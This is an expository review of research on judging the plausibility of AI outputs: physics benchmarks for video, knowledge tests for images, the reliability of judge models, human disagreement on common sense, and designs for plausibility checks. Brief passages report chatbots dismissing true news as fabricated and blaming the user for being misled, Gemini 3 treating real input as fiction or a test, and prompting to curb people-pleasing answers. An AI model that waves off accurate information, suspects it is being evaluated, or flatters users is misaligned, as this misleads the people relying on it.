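The software converts each measurement to a score from 1 to 5 and then rescales it to run from 0 to 100, so Seedance's 30.0 for mechanics corresponds to about 2.2 out of 5, not to 30% of clips being correct. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off points by hand, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. A lower score for mechanics than for visual quality doesn't establish that a model is worse at mechanics. Mechanics still seems to be a persistent weakness, because human raters in VideoPhy-2 also found that conservation of mass and momentum were among the laws generators broke most often.

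### What experts and ordinary viewers notice

Neither benchmark shows how many clips contain an error that a person would see. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had 90 people with science or engineering degrees search for physical errors in clips from five 2025 generators, including Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast. Each clip continued the first frame of a real video. Two experts examined each clip, and a more senior expert settled any disagreements. The experts found at least one error in 83.3% of clips that showed the action from outside and 93.5% of first-person clips set in a kitchen. The researchers had chosen scenes with a clear physical process, such as pouring or cutting, so the rates for ordinary requests are probably lower.

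They also showed 16 untrained viewers a mix of real clips and generated clips already known to contain clear errors. The score was the share of real clips that viewers accepted as realistic minus the share of faulty clips they accepted. For example, a viewer who accepts 90% of the real clips and 55% of the faulty ones scores 35 points, and one who accepts everything scores zero. Depending on the generator, viewers scored 25 to 37 points on outside views and 48 to 62 on first-person views.

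These scores are well above zero, but they suggest that ordinary viewers accept many faulty clips. An expert who can pause a clip may notice that ice grows as it melts, while someone watching it once might not. The experts' 83.3% is therefore a rate of physical errors, and the rate of absurd clips must be lower.

### Pictures that require unstated knowledge

Still images have no motion to measure, so their tests rely more on questions about what the picture shows. *WISE* (2025), by Niu, Ning and colleagues, used 1,000 prompts on culture, time, space and natural science to test whether generators could apply knowledge that the prompts left out. *KnowVis* (2026), by Yu, Wang and colleagues, introduced a larger successor. It was built at KlingAI Research, which is part of a company that makes image generators.

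KnowVis has 1,622 prompts that each test one piece of knowledge and 550 broader ones. If a prompt asks for parallel light rays passing through a convex lens, the picture should show the rays bending towards each other. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each picture. On the narrower prompts, a picture passes only if every required answer is right. A sample of 50 prompts had 288 required questions, or about six each. A generator that got each of six details right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 53% of its prompts (0.9⁶).

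Google's Nano Banana 2 performed best of the ten generators, and Midjourney V7 and Kling's own Image 3.0 Omni were among the weakest. Yu and colleagues also rewrote 240 prompts to state the missing facts as direct visual instructions. The pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8% overall, and from 33.3% to 66.7% on prompts that required recalling an unstated fact. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of very hard prompts, reports a similar gain for the generator GPT-Image-2.5, whose strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Some failures therefore come from not applying the relevant knowledge, as in the DoFaiR experiments, where adding historical facts to the request also helped. But most of the KnowVis prompts still failed even with the facts supplied.

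*Synthetic History* (2025) tests whether pictures of everyday activities, such as teaching music, fit the historical period they are meant to show. A language model reads each prompt, lists anachronisms that might appear in the picture, and writes a question to check for each one. For a picture of someone listening to music in the eighteenth century, the question might be whether the person is wearing headphones. If the answer were yes for 12 of 100 pictures, the rate for that anachronism would be 12%.

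This method does not require a historian to write an answer key, and it covers objects, which DoFaiR ignores. But it finds only the anachronisms that the language model lists. If the list includes headphones but not wristwatches, the test will miss a wristwatch on the listener's arm.

The study also found that image generators associate periods with artistic styles, even when the prompt doesn't name a style. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the seventeenth century in paintings, the related model SDXL showed the eighteenth in engravings, and FLUX.1 showed the 1990s in photographs. These are older generators, but any test of historical fit faces the same problem, because whether a style is an anachronism depends on what the image is meant to be. Nobody could have photographed a seventeenth-century street, but a schoolbook might reasonably illustrate one with a picture that looks like a photograph.

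### What automatic judges miss

Automatic judges seem to do best when each question is about one visible detail. In KnowVis, Gemini's answers matched people's labels on 94.5% of the questions for 480 pictures. However, the published figures imply that people marked only about 21% of the details as errors, so a judge that approved everything would still have matched 79% of the labels. Gemini found 80% of the errors. When Yu and colleagues ran the same judge again with the same settings, it found only 74%, and GPT-5.5 found 69%.

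*ImagenWorld* (2026) looked at other faults in pictures and found that a judge model's scores agreed well with people's on whether a picture matched its prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the judge was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text.

Judge models are much weaker on the physics of video. In Physion-Eval, Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74% of faulty clips with an outside view and 90% of those with a first-person view. The highest scores among ten judge models were 19 points on outside views and 10 on first-person views, and untrained viewers scored higher for each of the five generators. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of 1,146 videos with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.54 for clarity but only 0.37 for plausibility.

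PVBench compared a judge model with measurements on the same physical aspects. The judge gave full marks 73.7% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for the measurements. But the reliability of measurements can depend on a model's settings. Raising one vision model's confidence setting, which determines which objects it detects, from 0.10 to 0.50 reduced the correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.13. Chen and colleagues chose the setting that agreed best with human ratings, so the agreement might be lower on new kinds of video.

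A judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. Milkey and colleagues measured how often a judge ranked a randomly chosen plausible clip above a randomly chosen implausible one, where guessing gives 0.50. When they asked whether a clip was physically plausible, many of the ten judge models scored close to 0.50. They then asked about specific errors, such as objects that vanish, float or pass through each other, and told the judges to ignore whether the robot had completed its task. On clips without a hidden property, the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, improved from 0.55 to 0.75.

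*PhyDetEx* (2025) found that judges caught more impossible events when the instructions said that the video was AI-generated, but they also rejected more plausible videos. A test of judges therefore needs both plausible and impossible videos. It also has to prevent judges from answering correctly without using the video. *TRAVL* (2025) reports that models could exploit the wording of the questions in an earlier test, Impossible Videos, without seeing any video. Its own test pairs plausible videos with implausible ones to make this harder.

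Some evidence supports automatic judges. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) compared its automatic checks with three human annotators on 180 generated videos and found that the checks agreed with individual people about as well as the people agreed with each other. The checks fell slightly short only on physical plausibility. This was also one of the two criteria on which people agreed least, because annotators differed on how jarring an event had to be to count as a violation, and low human agreement is easier to match.

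Automatic judges may also be good enough to compare generators even when they cannot reliably assess a single clip. In KnowVis, changing the judge never moved a generator by more than two places among ten, although the judges missed between a fifth and a third of the errors. But PhysicsLENS found that, on clips with a hidden property, giving every clip its generator's average human rating ranked the clips slightly better than the full automatic system did, at 0.72 against 0.71. These averages show which generators are better, but they are the same for every clip from a generator, so they can't be used to separate its impossible clips from its sound ones. A service that wants to stop impossible clips before customers see them needs a judge that can reliably assess each clip.

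### Do realism and physics improve together?

Several studies have found little or no connection between how good a video looks and whether its events are possible. Motamed and colleagues measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips and asking which was generated. The original Sora was the most convincing of the eight generators. Gemini picked out its clips only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but Sora also had the lowest Physics-IQ score, 10.0. Its frequent camera cuts explain part of that score, and eight generators are too few to rule out a connection. Bansal and colleagues compared individual clips instead and found a correlation of 0.09 between visual appeal and physical common sense. For still images, Midjourney V7 scored high on looks but low on knowledge in KnowVis.

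Some of the best generators, however, lead in both visual quality and plausibility. Seedance 2.5 has the highest visual quality in the PVBench table and the best average across the four physical columns. Nano Banana 2 led KnowVis on several measures, including knowledge and overall satisfaction. Physics scores have also risen as generators have become more realistic. The best score on the original Physics-IQ was 29.5 in January 2025, and by June 2026 the highest published score was 62.6, according to Rädsch and colleagues. That score came from a method designed to improve the physics of generated videos, so better visual quality alone does not explain it.

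The PVBench results suggest that how well a model follows prompts may predict its physical score better than its visual quality does. Across the six models tested, the average physical score correlates at about 0.3 with visual quality and 0.8 with prompt following. However, six models is a very small sample, and Seedance alone accounts for much of both correlations.

From Wan 2.1 to Wan 2.2, the video generator's visual quality improved more than its physical score. For video from text alone, visual quality rose from 63.4 to 68.1, while the average physical score fell from 36.8 to 35.2. When the generator also received a starting picture, visual quality rose from 59.2 to 66.6 and the physical score rose from 36.7 to 38.3.

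## Who decides what is plausible?

People who watch the same generated video sometimes disagree about whether it shows anything impossible. If ordinary people disagree about which outputs are absurd, the result of a plausibility check depends on whom the evaluator asks, and the check might only enforce the habits of the people who built it.

According to Penn Engineering's *The Commonalities of Common Sense*, people generally believe they have common sense, but they do not fully agree on what is true. Duncan Watts and Mark Whiting of the University of Pennsylvania developed a way to measure how much people agree, and later applied it to language models.

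### Ratings of 4,407 everyday statements

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, rated 4,407 statements. The statements came from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two AI datasets and other online participants. Each person saw 50 random statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

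Nearly everyone agreed on some statements. For example, 89% accepted that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic. Other statements divided people almost evenly, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 accepted.

A person's consensus score is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's opinion. The overall score, which Nguyen and colleagues call commonsensicality, is the square root of the product of the two.

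Each statement also gets a score, which is again the square root of the product of its consensus and its awareness. Consensus is twice the distance between one half and the share of people who agree with the statement, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's opinion.

The table shows invented answers from three people. The first word in each cell is the person's own opinion, and the second is their prediction of most people's opinion.

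| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Consensus | Awareness | Statement's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped spoon falls | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Guests should bring a gift | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, yes | 1/3 | 1 | 58% |
| Honesty always pays | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, no | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33% |
| Person's score | 67% | 82% | 82% | | | |

Two of the three people think that guests should bring a gift, so the consensus is 2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/3. All three correctly predict this majority, so the score is √(1/3 × 1), or 58%. Most people reject the statement about honesty, but only Chloe predicts that, so that statement scores lower, at 33%. Ben agrees with the majority on all three statements and predicts it on two, so Ben's score is √(1 × 2/3), or 82%. Chloe predicts the majority on all three statements but disagrees with it on one, which gives the same score.

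In the real data, the median person scored 79.4% and the median statement 70.1%.

### How the models compared

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. They compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated, and 25 of the models fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored about a third. Across all the statements, GPT-5 scored 75.7%, lower than the small open model Mistral-7B, which scored 80.4%.

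These scores measure agreement with a majority, not the ability to reason. GPT-5 shared the majority's opinion on 71.9% of statements but correctly predicted it on 79.6%, so its own opinion sometimes differed from the one it expected most people to hold. A strict reading of the statements might explain some of these differences. For example, GPT-4o disagreed that "People open a window when they feel hot" because the statement was not true of everyone, although people usually understand such a sentence as a generalisation.

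The wording of the prompt also matters. With an instruction meant to discourage the models from answering just to please the user, GPT-4o's score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, passing the human median of 79.4%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 76.8% to 63.7%. People also had a small advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority opinion. When the researchers gave each model a vote too, the scores rose by one to two points, which lifted only one more model above the human median.

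### Models as a substitute for a crowd

Human ratings are expensive, so an evaluator might want a model to predict how a group would vote. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by treating a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of a simulated population that agrees. For example, a probability of 90% means that 90 out of 100 simulated people agree. They calculated a score for each statement from this simulated population and compared it with the score from real people.

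The three best models had correlations between 0.41 and 0.43 with the human scores. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the human sample into two random halves, and the scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.60. Each half contained only 11 or 12 ratings per statement, so part of the difference between the two halves' scores is due to chance.

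Many models did badly because they gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even for statements that divided people. A judge model that does this could reject an output with near certainty when half of a human panel would accept it. The evaluator could not tell from the model's confidence that the case was open to dispute.

### Impossible events and social maxims

Defenders of plausibility checks can reply that people disagree about maxims and manners, but not about whether a fish can throw an elephant. The breakdown by statement type supports part of this reply.

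| Type of statement | Median score | Opposite type | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 78.5% | Opinions | 66.0% |
| The physical world | 78.1% | The social world | 66.5% |
| Everyday experience | 72.7% | Abstract rules | 67.1% |
| Literal language | 72.2% | Figures of speech | 63.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues present these figures as the scores of individual people. They are probably scores for statements, because the overall figure in the same row is 70.1%, the median for statements.

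People agreed more about facts and physical matters, as the reply predicts, but they were far from unanimous. For example, a statement would score 78% if 83% of people accepted it and 92% expected most others to accept it. One person in six would still disagree with it, which is a lot for a check that should flag only what almost anyone would reject.

However, the study did not ask about gross impossibilities. Its physical statements include "You are likely to find a shirt in closet", which a person who keeps shirts in a drawer could reasonably reject. The study also asked whether people agreed with each statement, not whether they found it plausible. Someone who doubts that showing up is 80% of success probably wouldn't call a chatbot's answer absurd for including that saying. News stories, campaign emails and aphorisms supplied 38% of the statements, and much of the disagreement about those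 is over politics or taste.

Other ratings suggest that people agree more about extreme cases. In the 2024 study of flawed benchmark items, the worst answers in CommonsenseQA averaged so low that most of their ratings must have been "impossible" or "technically possible". The defenders are therefore probably right about fish and elephants, but evaluators who also check answers about what a guest should bring to dinner will have to choose whose opinions to use.

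### Arguments that change people's ratings

Even one person's judgement can change after they read an argument. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that people can argue for or against any outcome that is neither certain nor impossible. For example, a dropped glass usually breaks, but it might well bounce if it lands on a trampoline.

They took 100 questions from the benchmarks Social IQA and CommonsenseQA and paired each question once with its official answer and once with a wrong answer, making 200 pairs. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the plausibility of each answer. People read the argument for, the argument against, or both, then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 to 5, the scale used in the 2024 study. Each pair received five ratings under each of these three conditions, 3,000 in all. The ratings without an argument came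 from the 2024 study.

The table shows people's average ratings.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, official | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, official | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

An argument against an official answer lowered its rating by more than a point. On Social IQA, official answers averaged almost 1.8 points higher than wrong answers before any arguments were given. But official answers with an argument against them averaged 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 for wrong answers with an argument for them.

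Official answers were also rated lower than in the earlier study when the argument supported them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when an argument calls an obvious answer plausible, readers may conclude that it is only plausible. The raters in the earlier study might also have been slightly more generous. Comparing only the new ratings avoids that problem, and these were still between 0.63 and 1.12 points higher with an argument for the answer than with one against it, depending on the benchmark and the type of answer.

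Seventeen language models rated the same material. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's. Arguments against official answers lowered the ratings that OpenAI's models gave by about 1.7 points. The other models' ratings fell by 1.1 to 1.2 points, about as much as people's. OpenAI's models may have been easier to persuade because another OpenAI model had written the arguments.

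These results suggest that an explanation can bias the labels people give after reading it. Chatbots often justify their answers, so a rater who reads the whole response is partly rating how persuasive it is. If an agent orders eggs for a café without a stove and adds a fluent paragraph about how versatile eggs are, some raters will probably rate the order as more plausible. The same paragraph may raise a judge model's rating even more. Evaluators can measure this effect by asking for one rating before the explanation and another after it.

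A rater can be right to change a rating, because an explanation can mention something the rater had overlooked, such as a delivery of stoves due that afternoon. The arguments in the experiment, however, offered only circumstances that might apply, not facts about the situation. One argument was that a bedroom is an implausible place to listen to the radio in private because people in many households share bedrooms. The wrong answers were also only mildly wrong, so the experiment does not show that an argument could persuade people of something absurd, such as a police officer having turned into a frog.

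### When models reject true news

Some true statements sound wrong to anyone who has missed the latest news. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it was not connected to the internet at first (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*). When Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it did not accept this and dismissed the news articles he showed it as fabricated (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). Once he switched on its search tool, it accepted the date and wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now" (TechCrunch, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*).

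A more serious case followed on 3 January 2026, when the United States attacked Venezuela and President Trump announced the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro, as Fortune (2026) reported. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired asked the free versions of four chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that credible reporting did not support the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Both suggested that sensational or false stories had misled the user. Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

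In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, attributes the errors to the technology itself, arguing that language models on their own are stuck at the time of their training. That is true of a model without other tools, but Claude and Gemini also rely on models trained before the attack, so the difference was probably in whether and how each service searched for news. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem. Two days after the attack, Republic World (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about it, and most gave accurate answers.

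ChatGPT's denial was false but plausible. The United States had not captured a foreign head of state in decades, and someone who had just woken up might have found the denial easier to believe than the news. A plausibility check based on the previous day's knowledge would have passed the denial and might have flagged the true report.

### Checks with out-of-date knowledge

Suppose a news assistant searches the web that morning and correctly drafts, "US forces have captured Nicolás Maduro." Before the user sees the draft, the service sends it to a judge model whose training data end in 2024 and which cannot search. The judge has no record of any attack, and its data describe Maduro as president, so it flags the draft. The service has the assistant redraft until a version passes, and the user receives a false denial.

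This failure is most likely when it does the most damage, because the more surprising an event is, the less plausible it looks and the more people ask about it. Fixed answer keys have the same weakness. In 2024, a sensible rater would have marked down any answer that named the head of the US Department of War, because it was then called the Department of Defense.

Access to search helps, but a model may also doubt what it finds. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user describes asking Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 who leads the Department of War. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but a summary of its reasoning shows that it first suspected the search results: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." In other cases, it treated the results as simulated or the date as part of a test. The user says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

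Another user, who writes a newsletter about AI, had a similar experience when asking the same model to edit a non-fiction article. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the model's reasoning treated the article as a "purely fictional scenario". In both cases, the model detected that the text conflicted with its training data, but it reinterpreted the situation instead of correctly concluding that its training data was out of date. Two users picked these examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

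Google's AI Overviews made the opposite mistake in 2024 when they presented The Onion's satire about eating rocks as real advice. A system could avoid repeating satire by rejecting every surprising search result, but it would then reject real news too. A plausibility score alone cannot separate satire from surprising news, because both surprise the reader. Evaluators would have to check the source, the date and whether independent outlets report the same event.

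Out-of-date knowledge is much less of a problem when checking whether an output is physically plausible or fits a distant historical period than when checking statements about current affairs. Next year, sand will still run out of an open funnel and Napoleon will still have died before the telephone was invented, but the names of presidents, government departments and AI models can change overnight.

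### What a stated frame can settle

Knowing the frame is enough to judge some surprising outputs but makes no difference for others. The examples below are invented, except for the rock advice, the news about Maduro and the saying about success.

| Output that may look wrong | Does stating the frame settle it? |
|---|---|
| A detective interviews a ghost | Yes, if the request was for a ghost story |
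| People should eat a small rock every day | Yes, if the text carries the label "satire" |
| A glass dropped from a table bounces | Yes, if the question mentions a trampoline |
| A tax form issued in 2026 has the date 2569 | Only if the rater knows the Thai calendar |
| The United States has captured Venezuela's president | No, the rater needs current news |
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January | No, the rater needs a reference work |
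| Eighty percent of success is showing up | No, people simply disagree |

Fiction, satire and hypotheticals are the easiest cases, provided that the output is clearly identified as such. The Onion's advice to eat rocks was no longer presented as satire when it reached Google's users. A label should not excuse every answer, though, because the check would be useless if a chatbot could avoid every objection by calling its answer hypothetical.

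Cultural differences are harder because the rater has to know the culture as well as the frame. Thailand's official calendar is 543 years ahead of the Western one, so 2569 is the correct year on a Thai form issued in 2026. A rater in Ohio might flag the form even after reading the word "Thai", while one in Bangkok would see nothing odd. The studies of human judgement described here provide little evidence about such differences. All but ten of the people originally recruited for the ratings Nguyen and colleagues used were in the United States, and Palta and colleagues also used American raters. Disagreement across the world is probably greater than either study found.

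Nguyen and colleagues' method would work with any population, so an evaluator could recruit raters from the group an output is meant for. For a Thai tax form, that means people who file taxes in Thailand. Letting that group decide what is plausible is better than applying a single worldwide standard, but it is impractical for a chatbot that serves hundreds of countries and regions and often has no information about where the user lives.

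Surprising truths are different because asking more people may not help. Many people in the northern hemisphere would guess that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, and a majority vote would then reject a correct statement. The commonsensicality score has the same limitation because it uses majority opinion as its standard, so a model that shares a popular misconception scores higher than one that answers correctly. For established facts, a factuality test can correct the majority's error.

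A new discovery may not be in any reference work yet. In 1799 the English naturalist George Shaw described a platypus specimen from Australia that looked like a four-legged animal with a duck's beak attached to its head. He suspected a fake, as most people probably would have, and accepted the beak as real only after examining it closely.

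## How could a plausibility check be built and scored?

A plausibility check can follow Shaw's example with the platypus and look for better evidence when the verdict is doubtful.

### One request, five steps

Suppose a parent in Oslo writes to an assistant, "My son turns six on Saturday 12 December. Plan an outdoor party from noon to four." The assistant suggests grilling sausages in the snow, picking ripe strawberries in the garden, skating at the park rink and having each guest give a ten-minute speech.

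The evaluator starts by stating the frame, which in this case is a practical plan that a family will follow on a known date, not a story. The record should also include the product's instructions to the model, because these can change the answer.

Next, the evaluator lists the constraints that the context implies. The guests are probably about six years old. Oslo is cold in December, nothing ripens outdoors, and the sun sets soon after three. The evaluator writes this list before reading the plan so that a persuasive explanation in the plan can't influence the list.

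The evaluator then tests each part of the plan against the list and grades how badly it fits.

| Part of the plan | Relevant constraint | Verdict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grill sausages in the snow | Winter weather | Fits | 0 |
| Give ten-minute speeches | Six-year-old guests | Possible but unlikely | 1 |
| Pick ripe strawberries | Nothing ripens outdoors | Impossible | 2 |
| Skate at the park rink | The rink must be open | Doubtful | None yet |

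The plan as a whole also needs a check. With twelve guests, the speeches would take up two hours of a four-hour party.

An evaluator could grade absurdity, rather than danger, by adapting four categories from *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025): 0 for probable (chilling a drink with ice), 1 for improbable (with snow), 2 for impossible (with fire) and 3 for inconceivable (with "yesterday"). The categories don't cover situational fit well, because walking to a car wash without the car is possible. Grade 2 should therefore also include anything that defeats the purpose of the request.

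Finally, the evaluator checks doubtful cases against a current source or with a suitable person. The evaluator can check the rink's website to see whether the rink is open. A rater in Sydney might doubt the sausages, but a parent in Oslo could confirm that they are fine. Whatever these checks find, the plan should go back for revision because of the strawberries.

### Fixed rules and limits

Fixed rules suit constraints that a programmer can express as a number or a list. For the party, software could look up the time of sunset and reject any daylight activity that starts later. This rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. A rule about strawberries would need a calendar of ripening times, which developers probably wouldn't add to a party planner until it had suggested strawberries in December.

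Even one question can require many rules. To score answers about the car wash, Jo used 14 text patterns for advice to drive, 9 for advice to walk and 12 for recognising that the car has to be there. Under InterviewMate's full instructions, six answers recommended driving. All six would have passed a check of the recommendation alone, but only two matched a pattern for the reason.

### Matched pairs of prompts

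A matched pair is two prompts that differ in one detail, which should change the answer. For example, picking strawberries makes sense for a party in July but not in December. A model that suggests it for both months has not accounted for the season. A model that suggests it for neither might generally avoid suggesting strawberry picking, so its sensible December plan would be weak evidence that it accounted for the season.

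*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 such pairs. Each pair offers a choice between an easy option and one that an unstated requirement makes necessary. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the requirement, because a lamp is light enough to carry. The researchers gave each prompt to ten models seven times.

A model's selectivity is how often it chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, minus how often it does so when the requirement is absent. A model that always answered "drive" would score 0 (100% − 100%), even though it would get every question like the car wash one right.

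| | Chose the demanding option when required | Chose it when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the ten models when the requirement applied, but fourth when both halves of each pair counted. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

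Li and colleagues also used CORE-100 to test a popular remedy, telling the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. Selectivity did not clearly improve for any of the four models tested, and GPT-5.4 applied absent requirements about five percentage points more often. Jo's instruction to write down the situation and task worked far better, but Jo tested it on only one question, which had no matched version. An evaluator who has a model list the constraints should therefore have a person check the lists.

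Evaluators can also vary one detail across many values. Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured whether seven open models preferred walking or driving. Qwen3-32B switched from walking to driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need to bring the car shifted its preference, but a model that fully applied this requirement would have chosen driving to the car wash at every distance.

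Good pairs are expensive to make. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidates, and five people rated each of four versions of every candidate, for a total of at least 2,820 ratings. They discarded 41 candidates, including one about swimming across a river with one's belongings, which raters found implausible from the start. The raters earned $35 an hour, so at half a minute per rating, the ratings would have cost about $820, before training and audits. Once the pairs exist, software can score any number of models on them. But the pairs test how a model responds to context, and they can't be used to judge whether a single finished party plan is absurd.

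### A judge model with a written rubric

A judge model can read a whole plan and catch errors that nobody anticipated. For the party, its rubric could require it to identify any activity that six-year-olds could not sensibly do outdoors in Oslo on 12 December, name the constraint it breaks, and assign a grade from 0 to 3 or mark it as doubtful.

The rubric has to match the exact request. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100 whose correct grades they already knew. It graded all 480 correctly when the rubric contained only the question, the right answer and the model's answer. When they instead used a rubric that gave the same description of the hidden requirement for both halves of each pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the requirement was absent. A judge with a rubric for the December party could likewise wrongly reject the strawberries in July.

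The perfect score with the first rubric shows that the judge could compare an answer with a key. A judge that checks party plans has no key and must rely on its own knowledge.

| Method | Cost of preparation | Cost of use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Writing and updating the rules | Almost none | Misses errors that nobody predicted |
| Matched pairs | Writing the pairs and paying raters | Several answers per prompt | Cannot judge a single finished output |
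| Judge model | Writing a rubric and labelling a sample by hand | At least one model call per output | May share the tested model's errors |

The methods work best together. A service could run the rules on every output, use a judge to check what the rules cannot express, and test both the assistant and the judge with matched pairs before release.

### How well do language models judge plausibility?

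Several studies have found language models unreliable at this, although most tested older or smaller models than an evaluator would choose today.

*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) compared how 86 native speakers and three language models interpreted 40 Turkish sentences, each with two possible readings. One sentence is about the bodyguard of a fashion model who ran away from reporters. Either person could have run away, but the fashion model is the more plausible choice. General knowledge favoured the noun in the fashion model's position in half of the sentences and the noun in the bodyguard's position in the other half. The table shows how often the speakers and the language models chose the more plausible reading.

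| | Fashion model's position favoured | Bodyguard's position favoured | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.7% | 65.2% | 69% |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small Turkish version) | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Turkish GPT-2 favoured the same position equally often regardless of which reading was more plausible. Qwen3 tended to go against plausibility, but Karakaş tested it on only 20 sentences. The tasks also differed, since people answered a question about who had done what, while Karakaş compared the probabilities that the models gave to two continuations. The study is good evidence that people use plausibility to interpret sentences, but weak evidence about how a leading model would answer a direct question.

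Riccardi and Desai (2023), in *The Two Word Test*, asked three chatbots to rate 1,768 pairs of nouns that people had already rated from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). For example, "baby boy" makes sense and "goat sky" does not. The researchers counted a chatbot's rating as a failure if it had less than a 5% chance of coming from the range of human ratings for that pair. GPT-4 failed on 23.4% of the pairs, Bard on 42.7% and GPT-3.5 on 49.3%.

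In a simpler version, the chatbots only had to answer "makes sense" or "nonsense". The published statistics imply the following error rates.

| Chatbot | Nonsense pairs accepted | Meaningful pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13% | 25% |
| Bard | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7% |

In a Sun Journal article for general readers, Desai attributes the poor results largely to models finding meaning where there is little. That fits GPT-3.5, but in the 2023 test GPT-4 more often made the opposite error of judging meaningful pairs to be nonsense. Used as a plausibility check, GPT-4 would have missed 13% of the nonsense pairs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the meaningful ones. The University of South Carolina's *A penny for your bots* (2024) reports that newer models, including Claude 3 Opus, also did poorly compared with people in a later round.

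The test partly measures knowledge of established phrases. "Ball beach" is not one, but as Desai acknowledges, it could describe a beach covered with balls. A model that accepts it may be interpreting the phrase generously, and might still reject an implausible plan, such as picking strawberries in the snow.

A judge's verdict should also stay the same when irrelevant wording changes. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, systems based on language models judge plausibility inconsistently when a general concept replaces a specific one or the reverse. For example, a system might accept "a person knits a scarf" but reject "a grandfather knits a scarf". The experiments date from 2021, but an evaluator can easily repeat the test on a new judge by swapping such words.

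Events that are possible but surprising are especially hard to judge. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unlikely, or from a brake, which is impossible. "Brake" can seem the more natural word because it is related to cars. On pairs like this, every model scored at or below chance (50%), and larger models did no better. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and all the impossible sentences involved an object doing something only a living being can do.

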